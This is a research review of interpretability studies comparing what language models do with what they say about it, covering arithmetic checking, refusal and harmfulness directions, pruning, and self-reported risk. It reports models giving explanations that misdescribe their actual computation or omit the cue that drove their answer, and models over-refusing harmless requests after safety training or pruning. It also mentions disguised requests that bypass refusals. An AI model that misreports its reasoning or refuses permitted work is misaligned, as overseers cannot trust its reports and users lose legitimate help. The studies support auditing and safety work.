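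A linear probe might miss a result that is present in a more complicated form. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) makes this less likely for at least one larger model, Qwen3-4B. Its probes were small neural networks, which can read more complicated patterns, but the sum still became readable abruptly at layer 24 of 36. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) instead describes a gradual process, in which the number probes read gets closer to the true answer from layer to layer. Both findings might be compatible with a late check failing, though for different reasons. Either would be a problem for an early check, because a rough estimate of 13 in a middle layer isn't enough to reliably rule out 16.

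The same work on numbers found that a correct result can also fail to reach the written answer. When models got a calculation wrong, probes found the right result inside them in 56.8% of cases for subtraction, 26.3% for multiplication and 94.4% for division. So in addition to the gap between acting and judging, a model can compute a result and use it for neither.

Bertolazzi and colleagues next supplied the missing result to the early layers. They took Qwen-2.5-1.5B's activations from layer 22 at the first digit of the equation's result and added them to the activations in layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on repeated errors rose from 12% to roughly 93%. Accuracy on errors in the equation alone fell only a little, so the addition left the normal check largely intact.

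The choice of positions suggests why this worked so well. At the first digit of "16", the model's top layers are predicting the next digit, and since 5 + 8 is 13, they probably predict a 3. Adding that state to the position of the 6 mixes a 3 into it. The consistency heads then have a mismatch to detect when they compare it with the 6 in "16 apples". This would also fit the more modest improvement in Llama-3.2-3B, which doesn't split numbers into digits and so has no second digit to predict. (Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the simplicity of their method.)

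If this is right, the repair gave the model's existing comparison better input rather than teaching the model to check sums. The repair shows that the verdict can use the computed result once it is available early enough. A useful further control, which Bertolazzi and colleagues don't report, would be to add the layer-22 state from a problem with a different sum, say 15, and see whether the model starts rejecting correct solutions. Training might move information to earlier layers less artificially, as it does for preferences in a case discussed later.

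### How separate the two circuits are

*The Validation Gap* describes computing and checking as structurally dissociated, but this claim is based on which layers their circuits occupy. Bertolazzi and colleagues calculated what proportion of connections the circuits for the two kinds of error have in common, but did not do the same for computing and checking. They also did not report whether patching the consistency heads leaves the model's addition intact, which is the test for a causal dissociation.

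A simple figure for the overlap between the computing and checking circuits would be hard to interpret. The computing circuits come from prompts that stop at the equals sign, while the checking circuits are mostly at the final number, several words later. The overlap measure counts a connection as shared only if it appears at the same position in both circuits, so computing and checking would share few connections even if the model used the same heads for both.

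*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) uses a design that would suit this question better. It finds a circuit for each of several tasks, measures how many connections the circuits share, and tests how well one task's circuit performs another task. In one control, the model rewrites an expression such as 2\*1+3 in words without calculating it. If that circuit overlapped with the one for calculating the same expression, the overlap could come from the shared input rather than shared arithmetic. Checking a sum needs the same kind of control, because the model has to process the digits in 5 + 8 both to calculate the sum and to judge "5 + 8 = 16".

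*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) gives some reason to expect overlap. It compared the neurons that matter most for arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems, and found a small set common to all three. Lower-ranked neurons were increasingly specific to one format. A model that reuses neurons across these formats could in principle also reuse them to judge whether a sum is correct, but the paper only compared tasks in which the model produces a result.

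Approximate circuits can also miss the cause of a failure. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested circuits for a task in which GPT-2, a small, older model, must choose the correct one of two names. One circuit was built by hand and three by automatic methods, including a refinement of edge attribution patching. The circuits matched the model on 97% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11% to 42% of those it got wrong. Restoring some omitted attention heads to the hand-built circuit raised its match on errors from 14% to 75%, with almost no loss elsewhere.

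This matters for the arithmetic study because Bertolazzi and colleagues searched for circuits using only pairs on which the models' judgments were correct, so the circuits explain successful checks. Changing the consistency heads and adding the layer-22 state provide better evidence about the failures, because both experiments used the repeated errors.

### Larger models and written reasoning

The four models are small and date from 2024, and the sums never exceed 18. The models were designed to write out their work on harder problems, but here each had to give its verdict in a single word. In an early version of their abstract, Bertolazzi and colleagues offered the layer order as an explanation of why "current LLMs" struggle to detect errors. They limited this claim to "smaller-sized LLMs" in the published version.

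Writing out the sum first should remove the timing problem, as the repair did artificially. Once a model has written "5 + 8 = 13", the 13 is part of the text, so it enters at the lowest layer like any other token, and a head in layer 12 can compare it with the 16.

Large reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer, often seem to check a solution by working out the answer themselves, which doesn't help when the answer is right but the reasoning is wrong. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) gave such models solutions to mathematical problems with a trivial flaw added to the reasoning but the correct final answer left in place. Models that were very good at producing solutions could fail drastically at judging these.

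The small models compared two numbers without calculating either, whereas the reasoning models calculated one and compared it with the other. In neither case did the model check the steps. For the reasoning models, judging apparently relies on the same process as solving, so a shared process does not guarantee a good check. (This evidence is behavioural, and doesn't identify the circuits involved.)

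### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and compares this with the model's own explanation of its method.

Lindsey and colleagues first trained a more readable replacement for parts of the model, made of 30 million *features*. A feature is active on relatively few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. They then built a graph showing which features influenced which others in producing the answer. They recorded the activity of each addition feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to work out what it does. The graph describes the replacement, so they treat it as a source of hypotheses, which they test by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

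For 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds into a feature for a sum near 92. The other path handles the last digit. It uses a memorised entry, much like a line in an addition table, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5.

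Together, the size estimate and the last digit determine the answer, because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate can be wrong by up to 4 in either direction without changing the result, so the model doesn't need to calculate the tens precisely.

The interpretability company Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a related mechanism, in which an addition module computes several remainders at once. For 6 + 8, the remainders are 0 when the sum is divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5, and 4 when divided by 10. The remainder for 10 is the last digit, which is the same for 14 and 4, so the module also needs other information, much as Haiku needs its estimate of the sum's size.

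Haiku uses the table entry for 6 and 9 in many places where nobody has asked for a sum, so a single representation supports quite different actions. For example, the entry helps predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the entry helps predict the 5. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The entry for 6 and 9 is also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45.

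Haiku's explanation of its method did not match the computation that Lindsey and colleagues traced. After Haiku had answered 95, they asked it to say briefly how it got there. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. When they traced the 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before, including those for the rough estimate and the table entry.

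The model's explanation is partly inaccurate. The model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get a final 5, but the explanation describes carrying the 1 and adding the tens exactly, whereas the graph shows the model computing an approximate sum. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, while the circuits that do the adding emerged from training on the task itself. There is no particular reason for the two to match. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether further training can make a model's explanations describe its actual mechanisms.

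This evidence comes from one sum in one model from October 2024, and Lindsey and colleagues present their examples as proof that a mechanism exists, not that it is typical. They got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also asked for the answer in one word. If Haiku had written out the carrying method first, its explanation could have described that text correctly, even if the model had computed the sum differently internally.

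Another limit is that the graph covers the computation behind 95 but not the one behind the explanation. To write that 6 + 9 = 15, the model has to add 6 and 9 again, and may well use the same table entry. The explanation could then share a component with the original calculation and still misdescribe it. A wrong description is good evidence that the model misreported its method, but much weaker evidence that the two outputs have nothing in common internally.

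### Whether an explanation reuses the computation

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tried to test this directly, using a case with a known cause. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that a domain expert had concluded that the answer was a particular option, which was always wrong. Across 2,116 questions and three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, adding this sentence raised the rate at which the models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from around 22%. Eftekharizadeh then asked these models, and a fourth added later, why they had chosen their answers. The explanations attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases for three of the four models, and in 6.4% for the other.

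If an explanation doesn't mention the expert, the sentence about the expert may still have influenced it, or may have had no effect on it. The text alone isn't enough to tell which, so Eftekharizadeh looked for the influence in three ways: identifying components that carried the effect, moving activations from the answering run into the explaining run, and finding a direction that encoded which option the expert had named.

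All three gave results that looked like evidence of reuse, but they all failed their controls in the three main models. The largest effect came from a direction that predicted the named option very well (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Changing the activations along it affected the explanation more than changing them along a comparable random direction did. But Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction by the same procedure after scrambling the labels, so that it could not encode the expert's choice. Changing the activations along this direction produced 61% to 76% of the same effect. Most of what looked like specific information about the expert was therefore a general effect of disturbing the model in that region.

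The model added later did pass the control on one measure. However, the real and scrambled directions had changed its activations by different amounts. Swapping the option the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's answer. Eftekharizadeh concludes that these experiments leave open whether the explanations draw on the cause of the answer.

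## Refusing a request, judging it harmful and producing harmful text

Eftekharizadeh could not find a direction that reliably tied a model's explanations to their cause. Arditi and colleagues had already found in 2024 that a single direction strongly influences whether a chat model refuses, and that adding it to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests. Because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, this direction might also represent harmfulness. A refusal and an answer about harm would then depend on the same state. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tests whether the direction represents both.

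### Two positions at the end of the prompt

In a chat model's prompt, a few fixed tokens follow each user message to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply begins. The model can attend to the entire request from both positions.

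Because a model usually refuses harmful requests and fulfils harmless ones, only the exceptions can show whether an activation reflects harm or refusal. For each layer, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused, and separately those for harmless requests that it fulfilled. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for each harmful request that the model had fulfilled and each harmless one that it had refused. None of the requests were disguised.

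At the last token of the request, the exceptions grouped by harmfulness, so a padlock question that the model goes on to refuse would lie among the harmless requests. At the last token of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so the same question would lie among the bomb-making requests. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens, and the last token of the request was the only one where both kinds of exception grouped by harmfulness in every model.

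A question that comes after a request can't change the activations at the request's tokens, so a refusal and a harm judgment can both depend on the harm signal there. The refusal signal appears at later tokens, where the activations behind the two outputs can differ.

Zhao and colleagues raise an objection to their own reading of the later position, which is that the activations there may still represent harmfulness and the model may have misjudged the exceptions. If the model judged the padlock question harmful, it would refuse it, and its activations would resemble those for other harmful requests. Clustering can't rule this out, so they turned to steering.

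### Turning "No" into "Certainly"

Zhao and colleagues obtained the harmfulness direction by taking the difference between the average activations of harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request. They obtained the refusal direction, also by subtraction, at the last token of the prompt. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method with 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts for both directions, so only the token position differs. Because the prompts have the same labels in both cases, the clustering results are the basis for naming one direction "harmfulness" and the other "refusal". In Llama 2, the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

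Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse it, so we can't tell the two apart by counting refusals. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a *reply inversion task*. The prompt states what a user wants to do, asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request, which the model would normally refuse, therefore calls for a word of agreement. A direction that encodes harm should push the model towards "Certainly", while one that only encourages words of refusal should push it towards "No".

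| The user wants to | No steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

These are Zhao and colleagues' illustrations of the typical result. Across harmless requests, steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

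The cake example is good evidence that the refusal direction doesn't encode harmfulness, because a harmfulness direction would have produced "Certainly". But the answer was already "No", so the example doesn't show that the refusal direction has no effect on it. In the bomb example, the refusal direction does change the answer, oddly making the model deny that making a bomb could cause harm. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this direction triggers words that express refusal, whereas the harmfulness direction changes the model's assessment of the request.

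So this is not a double dissociation. The harmfulness direction changes both the refusal and the answer. The refusal direction changes the refusal and can also change the answer, but apparently by favouring a word. If that's correct, the wording of an audit question matters a good deal. Asked "Is this request safe?", a model with the refusal direction added should again lean towards "No", which would now make the cake sound dangerous. The same mechanism might contribute to the padlock case, where a model that is inclined to refuse also says "No" when someone asks about harm. (Neither prediction follows from the published examples alone, but both would be easy to test.)

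Other results also suggest that the harm signal is more stable than the refusals. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the signal hardly changed. They also built a classifier, Latent Guard, that labels a request by the cluster its activations fall into. When persuasion got Qwen2 to comply with harmful requests, Latent Guard still identified 75% of them as harmful from the model's activations. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content, identified 17.8%.

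The harmfulness direction also varied more across risk categories than the refusal direction did. This would make sense if several kinds of harm signal feed into a shared final step that produces the refusal.

### Removing weights instead of adding directions

A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request still needs to be able to write the harmful reply. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, study this ability separately from refusing, detecting harm and explaining it. They prune the model rather than steer it, permanently setting a small number of its weights to zero, and then test what it can still do.

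To choose the weights, they collect harmful replies from a version of the model that no longer refuses, and give each weight *W* an importance score:

*I* = *W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*.

*L* is the loss on a harmful reply, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it, so a higher loss means a less likely reply. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −*W*, which changes the loss by roughly −*W* times the gradient ∂*L*/∂*W*, or −*I*. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.02 has a score *I* of −0.01, so removing it raises the loss by about 0.01 and makes the harmful reply slightly less likely. If the gradient were +0.02, removing the weight would make the reply more likely. Bertolazzi and colleagues used the same linear approximation for connections in their arithmetic circuits.

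Orgad and colleagues average the scores over 412 harmful requests and look for the most negative ones. Many of these weights will also matter for ordinary language, because a harmful reply needs grammar and general knowledge like any other. So they also score every weight on 412 harmless instructions, this time ignoring the sign, since a large effect in either direction is a reason to keep a weight. They then prune

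*S*(*p*, *q*) = *S*<sub>harmful</sub>(*q*) − *S*<sub>harmless</sub>(*p*).

The removed weights are those in the top fraction *q* for harmful replies but not in the top fraction *p* for harmless tasks. If 100 weights are in the first group and 70 of them are also in the second, only the other 30 are removed. Orgad and colleagues use separate validation data to choose the *p* and *q* that make harmful output rare with the least loss of the model's general knowledge.

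The resulting sets contain about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 of the 8 billion in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing them sharply reduced harmful output in this model and in two larger Qwen models, even when the researchers prevented the models from refusing. Most general abilities changed little, and instruction following declined the most. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model had essentially no effect.

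Weights that Orgad and colleagues identified from one kind of harm, such as malware, also mattered for unrelated kinds, such as hate speech. When they tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, they couldn't separate it from the rest of the model, so the method doesn't find a distinct set of weights for every ability.

### What the pruned models can still do

Pruned models refuse so often that Orgad and colleagues had to bypass the refusals to measure anything else. For the table below, they did this when measuring the harmfulness of replies, both detection rates and the quality of explanations. They measured the refusal rates in ordinary use.

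| | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after | Qwen2.5-14B before | Qwen2.5-14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of replies (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Calls harmful requests harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Calls harmless requests harmless | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Refuses harmful requests | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
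| Refuses to say whether a request is harmful | 2% | 18% | 0% | 91% |
| Refuses to explain why a request is harmful | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |

Pruning cut Llama's harmful output by 93%, far more than it reduced detection or explanation. Orgad and colleagues describe these other abilities as largely preserved, which is fair by comparison but slightly overstated. The pruned Llama called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%, and Qwen's explanation score fell by more than a quarter of the scale's full range.

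When asked whether a request was harmful, the pruned Qwen refused to answer about nine times in ten, but it could usually answer correctly once the researchers prevented refusals. Orgad and colleagues describe refusal as a gate in front of intact abilities. The ability to judge harm is therefore separate from the ability to produce harmful text, but pruning still changed almost every answer to these questions that an ordinary user would see. Refusals also rose on harmless questions about other topics, such as financial advice, where Llama's rate went from 2% to 70%.

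Orgad and colleagues found further support for the gate by pruning only some of the layers. Pruning the refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers had as much effect as pruning them in every layer. For the weights behind harmful replies, matching the full effect took a block of 16 of the 32 layers in Llama, and even half of the layers was not enough in the two Qwen models.

Orgad and colleagues report a double dissociation between refusing and producing harmful text. Pruning the weights for harmful text leaves refusals intact, and pruning a different set removes most refusals but leaves the model able to produce harmful text. Both of these are actions, so the more relevant comparison here is between producing harmful text and answering a question about harm. The evidence for that comparison is less symmetrical.

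In Qwen2.5-14B, Orgad and colleagues found weights whose removal disrupted detection. The model then answered "no" to every kind of request, harmful or harmless, and its harmfulness score fell from an already low 0.17 to 0.07. It may still have had information about harm, since Villuri and colleagues' small model answered "YES" to every conclusion even though its margins still separated valid from invalid ones. In Llama, no set of weights was selective for detection. Detection, general knowledge and coherence all got worse together as Orgad and colleagues removed more weights.

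Refusing and judging look less separate in Orgad and colleagues' pruning experiments than in Zhao and colleagues' steering experiments. Pruning refusal weights lowered the score for Llama's explanations of harm from 4.6 to 3.0, and the pruned Qwen recognised only 63% of harmful requests. An older method, which removes about 2,600 times as many weights, left Qwen writing fluent but wrong explanations. Qwen said a request to pirate software was harmful because "pirate software" was ambiguous and might refer to games about pirates.

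No two of the sets of weights for these abilities had more than about 3% of their combined weights in common, but removing one set often affected the other abilities. The small overlap doesn't mean the abilities are almost independent, because a weight can matter for an ability without being among the most important ones for it.

### Necessary but not sufficient

The pruning experiments show that harmful output depends on the removed weights, but not that these weights are enough to produce it. When Orgad and colleagues kept only those weights and set the rest to zero, the model collapsed. By contrast, Bertolazzi and colleagues tested sufficiency by checking whether their arithmetic circuits alone could reproduce the model's verdicts.

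The experiments provide limited evidence about sharing because the subtraction step deliberately excludes weights that matter for harmless tasks. The pruned set therefore leaves out whatever producing harmful text has in common with ordinary language use. Some of the excluded weights could also support judgments about harm. The result is compatible with a great deal of shared processing, followed or accompanied by a small part that only harmful replies need. The knowledge behind the harmful output does not reside in that small part, since further training largely restored the output.

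How separable this part is depends on the model's training. While losing at most five percentage points of accuracy on trivia questions, Orgad and colleagues could remove 48% of harmful output from the original Llama-3.1-8B and 92% from the version trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They also followed the open model OLMo-3 through its training stages, this time preventing refusals and allowing a loss of ten points. They could remove 39% of harmful output after supervised training on example replies, and 94% after the next stage, in which the model learned from comparisons between better and worse replies. The later stage may not be the cause, because the amount of training also increased, but the separation was not there from the beginning.

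### How much of the harm signal refusal uses

If the model has information about harm before it refuses, the refusal could depend on all of it or on a narrow part. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested this in OLMo-3 by patching a *moral subspace*, a set of three directions built from moral stories, fables and ethical judgments. Reblitz-Richardson copied increasingly large parts of this subspace between matched requests, starting with a single harm direction, and measured how much refusals and moral judgments changed.

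Moral judgments responded more strongly as the copied part grew, but copying moral content beyond the single harm direction made little difference to refusals. About three-quarters of the causal input to refusal lay outside the moral subspace. In this model, refusing and judging draw on some of the same content but use different amounts of it. A model like this could recognise that a request is cruel or unfair and still have no strong tendency to refuse it, because those properties hardly affect refusal. An auditor who asked it about the ethics of the request would get an accurate answer, but that answer would be a poor guide to whether the model would refuse.

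Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 lowered its refusal rate from 25% to zero but changed its score on moral judgments by only 0.02. This result supports Zhao and colleagues' finding that interventions on refusal can leave judgments of harm unchanged, though moral judgment is broader than the yes-or-no question about harm.

Reblitz-Richardson also compared the direction for refusing with the direction for making a moral judgment, both at the token just before the reply. The cosines were 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B. A random baseline that assumes thousands of independent dimensions is a poor comparison here, because the activations at this token vary along only about 8 to 15 dimensions, where unrelated directions can easily have a cosine of 0.4. The values for OLMo-3 and Llama are well below that, but Qwen's is much less conclusive.

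Some of this separation is expected from the architecture. The model represents the content of a request mainly at the request's own tokens and the decision at the final token, so a content direction and a decision direction are unlikely to align. Zhao and colleagues' cosine of 0.1 has the same limitation, since they took their two directions from different positions. The steering results are much stronger evidence than the low cosine between the vectors.

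The patching result is from one model and 42 pairs of requests, and other models behaved differently. Refusals in Llama appeared to depend on broad moral content. Refusals in Qwen used more than the single harm direction, but the sample was too small to show how much more. In the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, refusal depended on harm, but the written reasoning could change whether the model refused. How much refusing and judging share may differ between models, even those of similar size.

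The moral subspace and the refusal direction also form at different stages of training. OLMo-3's moral subspace was already in place by the end of pretraining. Later training rotated it by about 40 degrees and then left it unchanged. The refusal direction was largely new, with a cosine of 0.155 to its closest counterpart in the pretrained model. An exploratory report, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, found a similar continuity for harmfulness. Directions from late in pretraining could steer the finished model modestly, while directions from any later stage of training worked much better. A model can thus have a usable representation of harm well before it learns to refuse, but this order doesn't guarantee that refusal will use all of that representation.

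### Training refusals to follow the harm signal

If refusals sometimes fail to follow the harm signal, developers could try to train the two together. Chua and colleagues do this with HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling). They first compared the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B and found them close together around layer 12 of 32 and furthest apart in layers 20 to 28. So even within one model, whether harmfulness and refusal look like one representation or two can depend on the layer.

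Chua and colleagues built a second harmfulness direction by averaging activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply and taking the difference between harmful and harmless replies. Some harmful requests were disguised well enough that the model showed little sign of recognising harm before it replied, yet its activations moved along this direction as it wrote the harmful text. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while producing it. They may be right, but harmful and harmless replies also differ in topic and vocabulary, and the direction would pick up those differences too. If the conclusion holds, the model could answer a question about harm differently before and after it starts replying.

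One of their results complicates the idea that the refusal direction determines what the model does. For one family of disguised requests, the model complied even though the refusal direction was active at the end of the prompt and the harmfulness direction was not.

HARC adds a small set of trainable weights and penalises the model when either signal is too weak on a harmful prompt. Let *p*<sub>harm</sub> be the cosine between the activations at the last token of the request and the harmfulness direction, and *p*<sub>ref</sub> the cosine between the activations just after the request and the refusal direction. With a target level *m*, the penalty is

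*L*<sub>h</sub> = max(0, *m* − *p*<sub>harm</sub>) + max(0, *m* − *p*<sub>ref</sub>).

Suppose *m* is 0.5 and a harmful prompt has a harm signal of 0.6 but a refusal signal of only 0.1. The first term is zero and the second is 0.4, so training strengthens the refusal signal. On harmless prompts, the penalty discourages positive values of either signal. Chua and colleagues apply the same penalties during the reply. They also add one term that trains explicit refusals and another that keeps the model's behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original.

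| | Disguised harmful requests that succeed | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard safety training | 15.7% | 23.9% | 0.647 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 0.714 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard safety training | 25.7% | 33.9% | 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 0.717 |

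XSTest consists largely of harmless requests that sound dangerous, like the padlock question. Standard safety training on the same data made models refuse these more often, whereas HARC made them refuse less often and still blocked more harmful requests. This is consistent with refusals having come to depend on harmfulness itself. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coupling, because HARC also includes the term that preserves behaviour on harmless prompts, and that term alone could account for many of the avoided refusals.

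It is also unclear how far HARC causally links the two signals. Each part of the penalty can fall without the other, so training could strengthen harm recognition and refusal separately, as long as both end up active on the same prompts. This resembles the causal bypassing that Morris and Plunkett describe for self-reports. After training, the two directions were much closer together in the trained layers and those above them, but directions built from the same harmful and harmless prompts would move closer whether or not training linked them causally. A more direct test would be to add the harmfulness direction before and after training and check whether refusals follow more reliably afterwards. Kocielnik and colleagues steer models this way with directions for risk-taking. One could also ask the model whether each request is harmful, and check whether its answers predict its refusals better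 after training than before.

HARC helped least against a family of disguised requests that activated neither direction before the reply and only weakly activated them during it. In Llama, their success rate fell only from 35% to 29%. The training strengthens an existing harm signal, and these requests produced very little of one. A model that misses the harm in a request may well comply and then call the request harmless, so its action and answer would agree but both would be wrong.

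## Taking risks in a game and describing oneself as a risk-taker

Besides asking models whether a request is harmful, auditors ask them about themselves, for example how willing they are to take risks, and hope the answers will predict what the models do. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11 models with four tasks. One was a card game that measures risk-taking, and the others measured sycophancy (whether a model changes its answer when someone disagrees), honesty (whether its confidence matches its accuracy) and implicit bias. The models also rated statements about how they intended to act in each task, either before the task in the same conversation or in a separate conversation.

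The table gives the average correlation between a model's ratings and its behaviour, where 1 means the ratings predict the behaviour perfectly and 0 means they don't predict it at all.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

With the tasks pooled, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Giving the models characters to play made their self-reports more stable but did not restore the correlation. A general personality questionnaire predicted almost nothing, even in the same conversation.

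The sycophancy result shows how a shared conversation can create agreement between a model's answers and its actions. The models' ratings were fairly stable from one conversation to another (0.59), but their behaviour was not (−0.02). Qwen 235B's behaviour almost reversed (−0.96), so it gave in most often after the questionnaire in the settings where it gave in least often without one. The questionnaire therefore changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict, because a model that has just rated a policy tends to adopt it.

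For the card game, the correlation was weak in both arrangements, and the drop from 0.22 to 0.12 was not statistically significant. Low correlations were likely because the study compares runs of the same model that differ in little more than sampling settings and system prompts. Across conversations, ratings for the card game correlated with each other at only 0.23, and behaviour at 0.41. With measures this unstable, the expected correlation between them is at most roughly √(0.23 × 0.41) = 0.31, even if one trait drives both. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites research in which human self-reports and behavioural measures of the same trait, including risk preference, also correlated weakly, at about 0 to 0.20.

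### The same push during a game and a questionnaire

We can learn little from correlations this weak about what happens inside a model. In their October 2026 steering study, Kocielnik and colleagues therefore added the same direction to a model's activations while it played a game and while it filled in a questionnaire. They tested four open models: OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

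In the first game, the Columbia Card Task, 32 cards lie face down. Most add points, but turning over a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round. The model sees the number of loss cards and the stakes, and states in advance how many cards it would turn over. In the second game, the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon adds a little money, but the money is lost if the balloon bursts, which happens at an unknown point. The model states how many times it would pump.

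The two questionnaires differ in how closely they resemble the games. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 statements about personality, such as "is talkative", but none about risk. Kocielnik and colleagues combine its five traits into a risk profile, because people who take more risks tend to score high on extraversion and openness and low on neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness. DOSPERT asks respondents how likely they would be to do each of 30 risky things, such as taking a skydiving class or betting a day's income on a poker game.

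The card game's score is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the model turns more than 16 cards, divided by the probability that it turns 16 or fewer. The other scores work the same way. Kocielnik and colleagues steer the model once towards risk and once away from it, and call the difference between the two scores the *swing*. For example, if the probability of turning more than 16 cards is 29% when the model is steered away from risk and 71% when it is steered towards it, the score goes from about −0.9 to 0.9. That is a swing of 1.8, about the typical effect of one of their stronger directions.

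Some models react more than others to any push, so each swing is divided by the standard deviation of the swings that random directions produce in the same model. Only effects beyond 3.5 standard deviations count.

The steering directions came from four sources:

| Source | What the two sides of the contrast are | Median effect on behaviour | Median effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Commands or intentions to take risks in the game, or to avoid them | 6.2 | 6.9 on BFI, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
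| The model's own choices | Game situations in which it would pick a high number, or a low one | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk dispositions | Descriptions of a daring person, or a cautious one | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | Personality descriptions that never mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions from the two kinds of personality description moved self-report in 31 of 40 cases and behaviour in none of 40. (A case is one direction in one model, measured on one game or questionnaire.) Directions from the model's own choices moved behaviour in all 16 cases, but mostly affected self-report no more than random directions did. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) had already used directions derived from a Gemma model's choices to change how it gambled. Only directions from task instructions moved both, changing behaviour in 11 of 16 cases and self-report in 24 of 32.

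This pattern held at up to eight times the original steering strength. It also held when the same texts were put in the prompt, which typically had about 11 times the effect of steering. With the texts in the prompt, behaviour made up about 15% of the combined effect of the personality descriptions, compared with 51% for the task instructions. So reading a description of a daring person changes what a model says about itself much more than how it plays.

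### What the two kinds of direction represent

A direction from one game kept only 7% of its effect when the model played the other, even though both the card game and the balloon game involve taking risks. The direction therefore can't represent a general willingness to take risks, and there is little reason to expect it to change the model's answers about skydiving. The apparent double dissociation between reported and enacted risk may partly reflect how specific these directions are to each game.

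The way Kocielnik and colleagues found these directions suggests a narrower interpretation. They compared card-game boards on which the model would turn many cards with boards on which it would turn few. These boards also differ in their loss cards and stakes, so the directions may partly encode how favourable a board looks. If so, steering along them could make the model turn more cards by making the odds seem better, without making it more willing to take risks. Comparing different choices on the same board would help to separate the model's willingness to take risks from its assessment of the board.

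The self-report scores have a different problem, which Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured in 56 models. They describe an answer *x* as

*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b*,

plus noise. Here *m* is the middle of the scale, *θ* is the trait, and *b* is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the statement. For ordinary statements *k* is 1, and for reversed ones it is −1. On a scale from 1 to 5, an anxious respondent with *θ* = 4 and no bias gives "I worry about things" a 4 and "I keep my cool" a 2. A respondent with an average *θ* of 3 and a bias of 1 gives both a 4. The two look identical if the questionnaire contains only ordinary statements.

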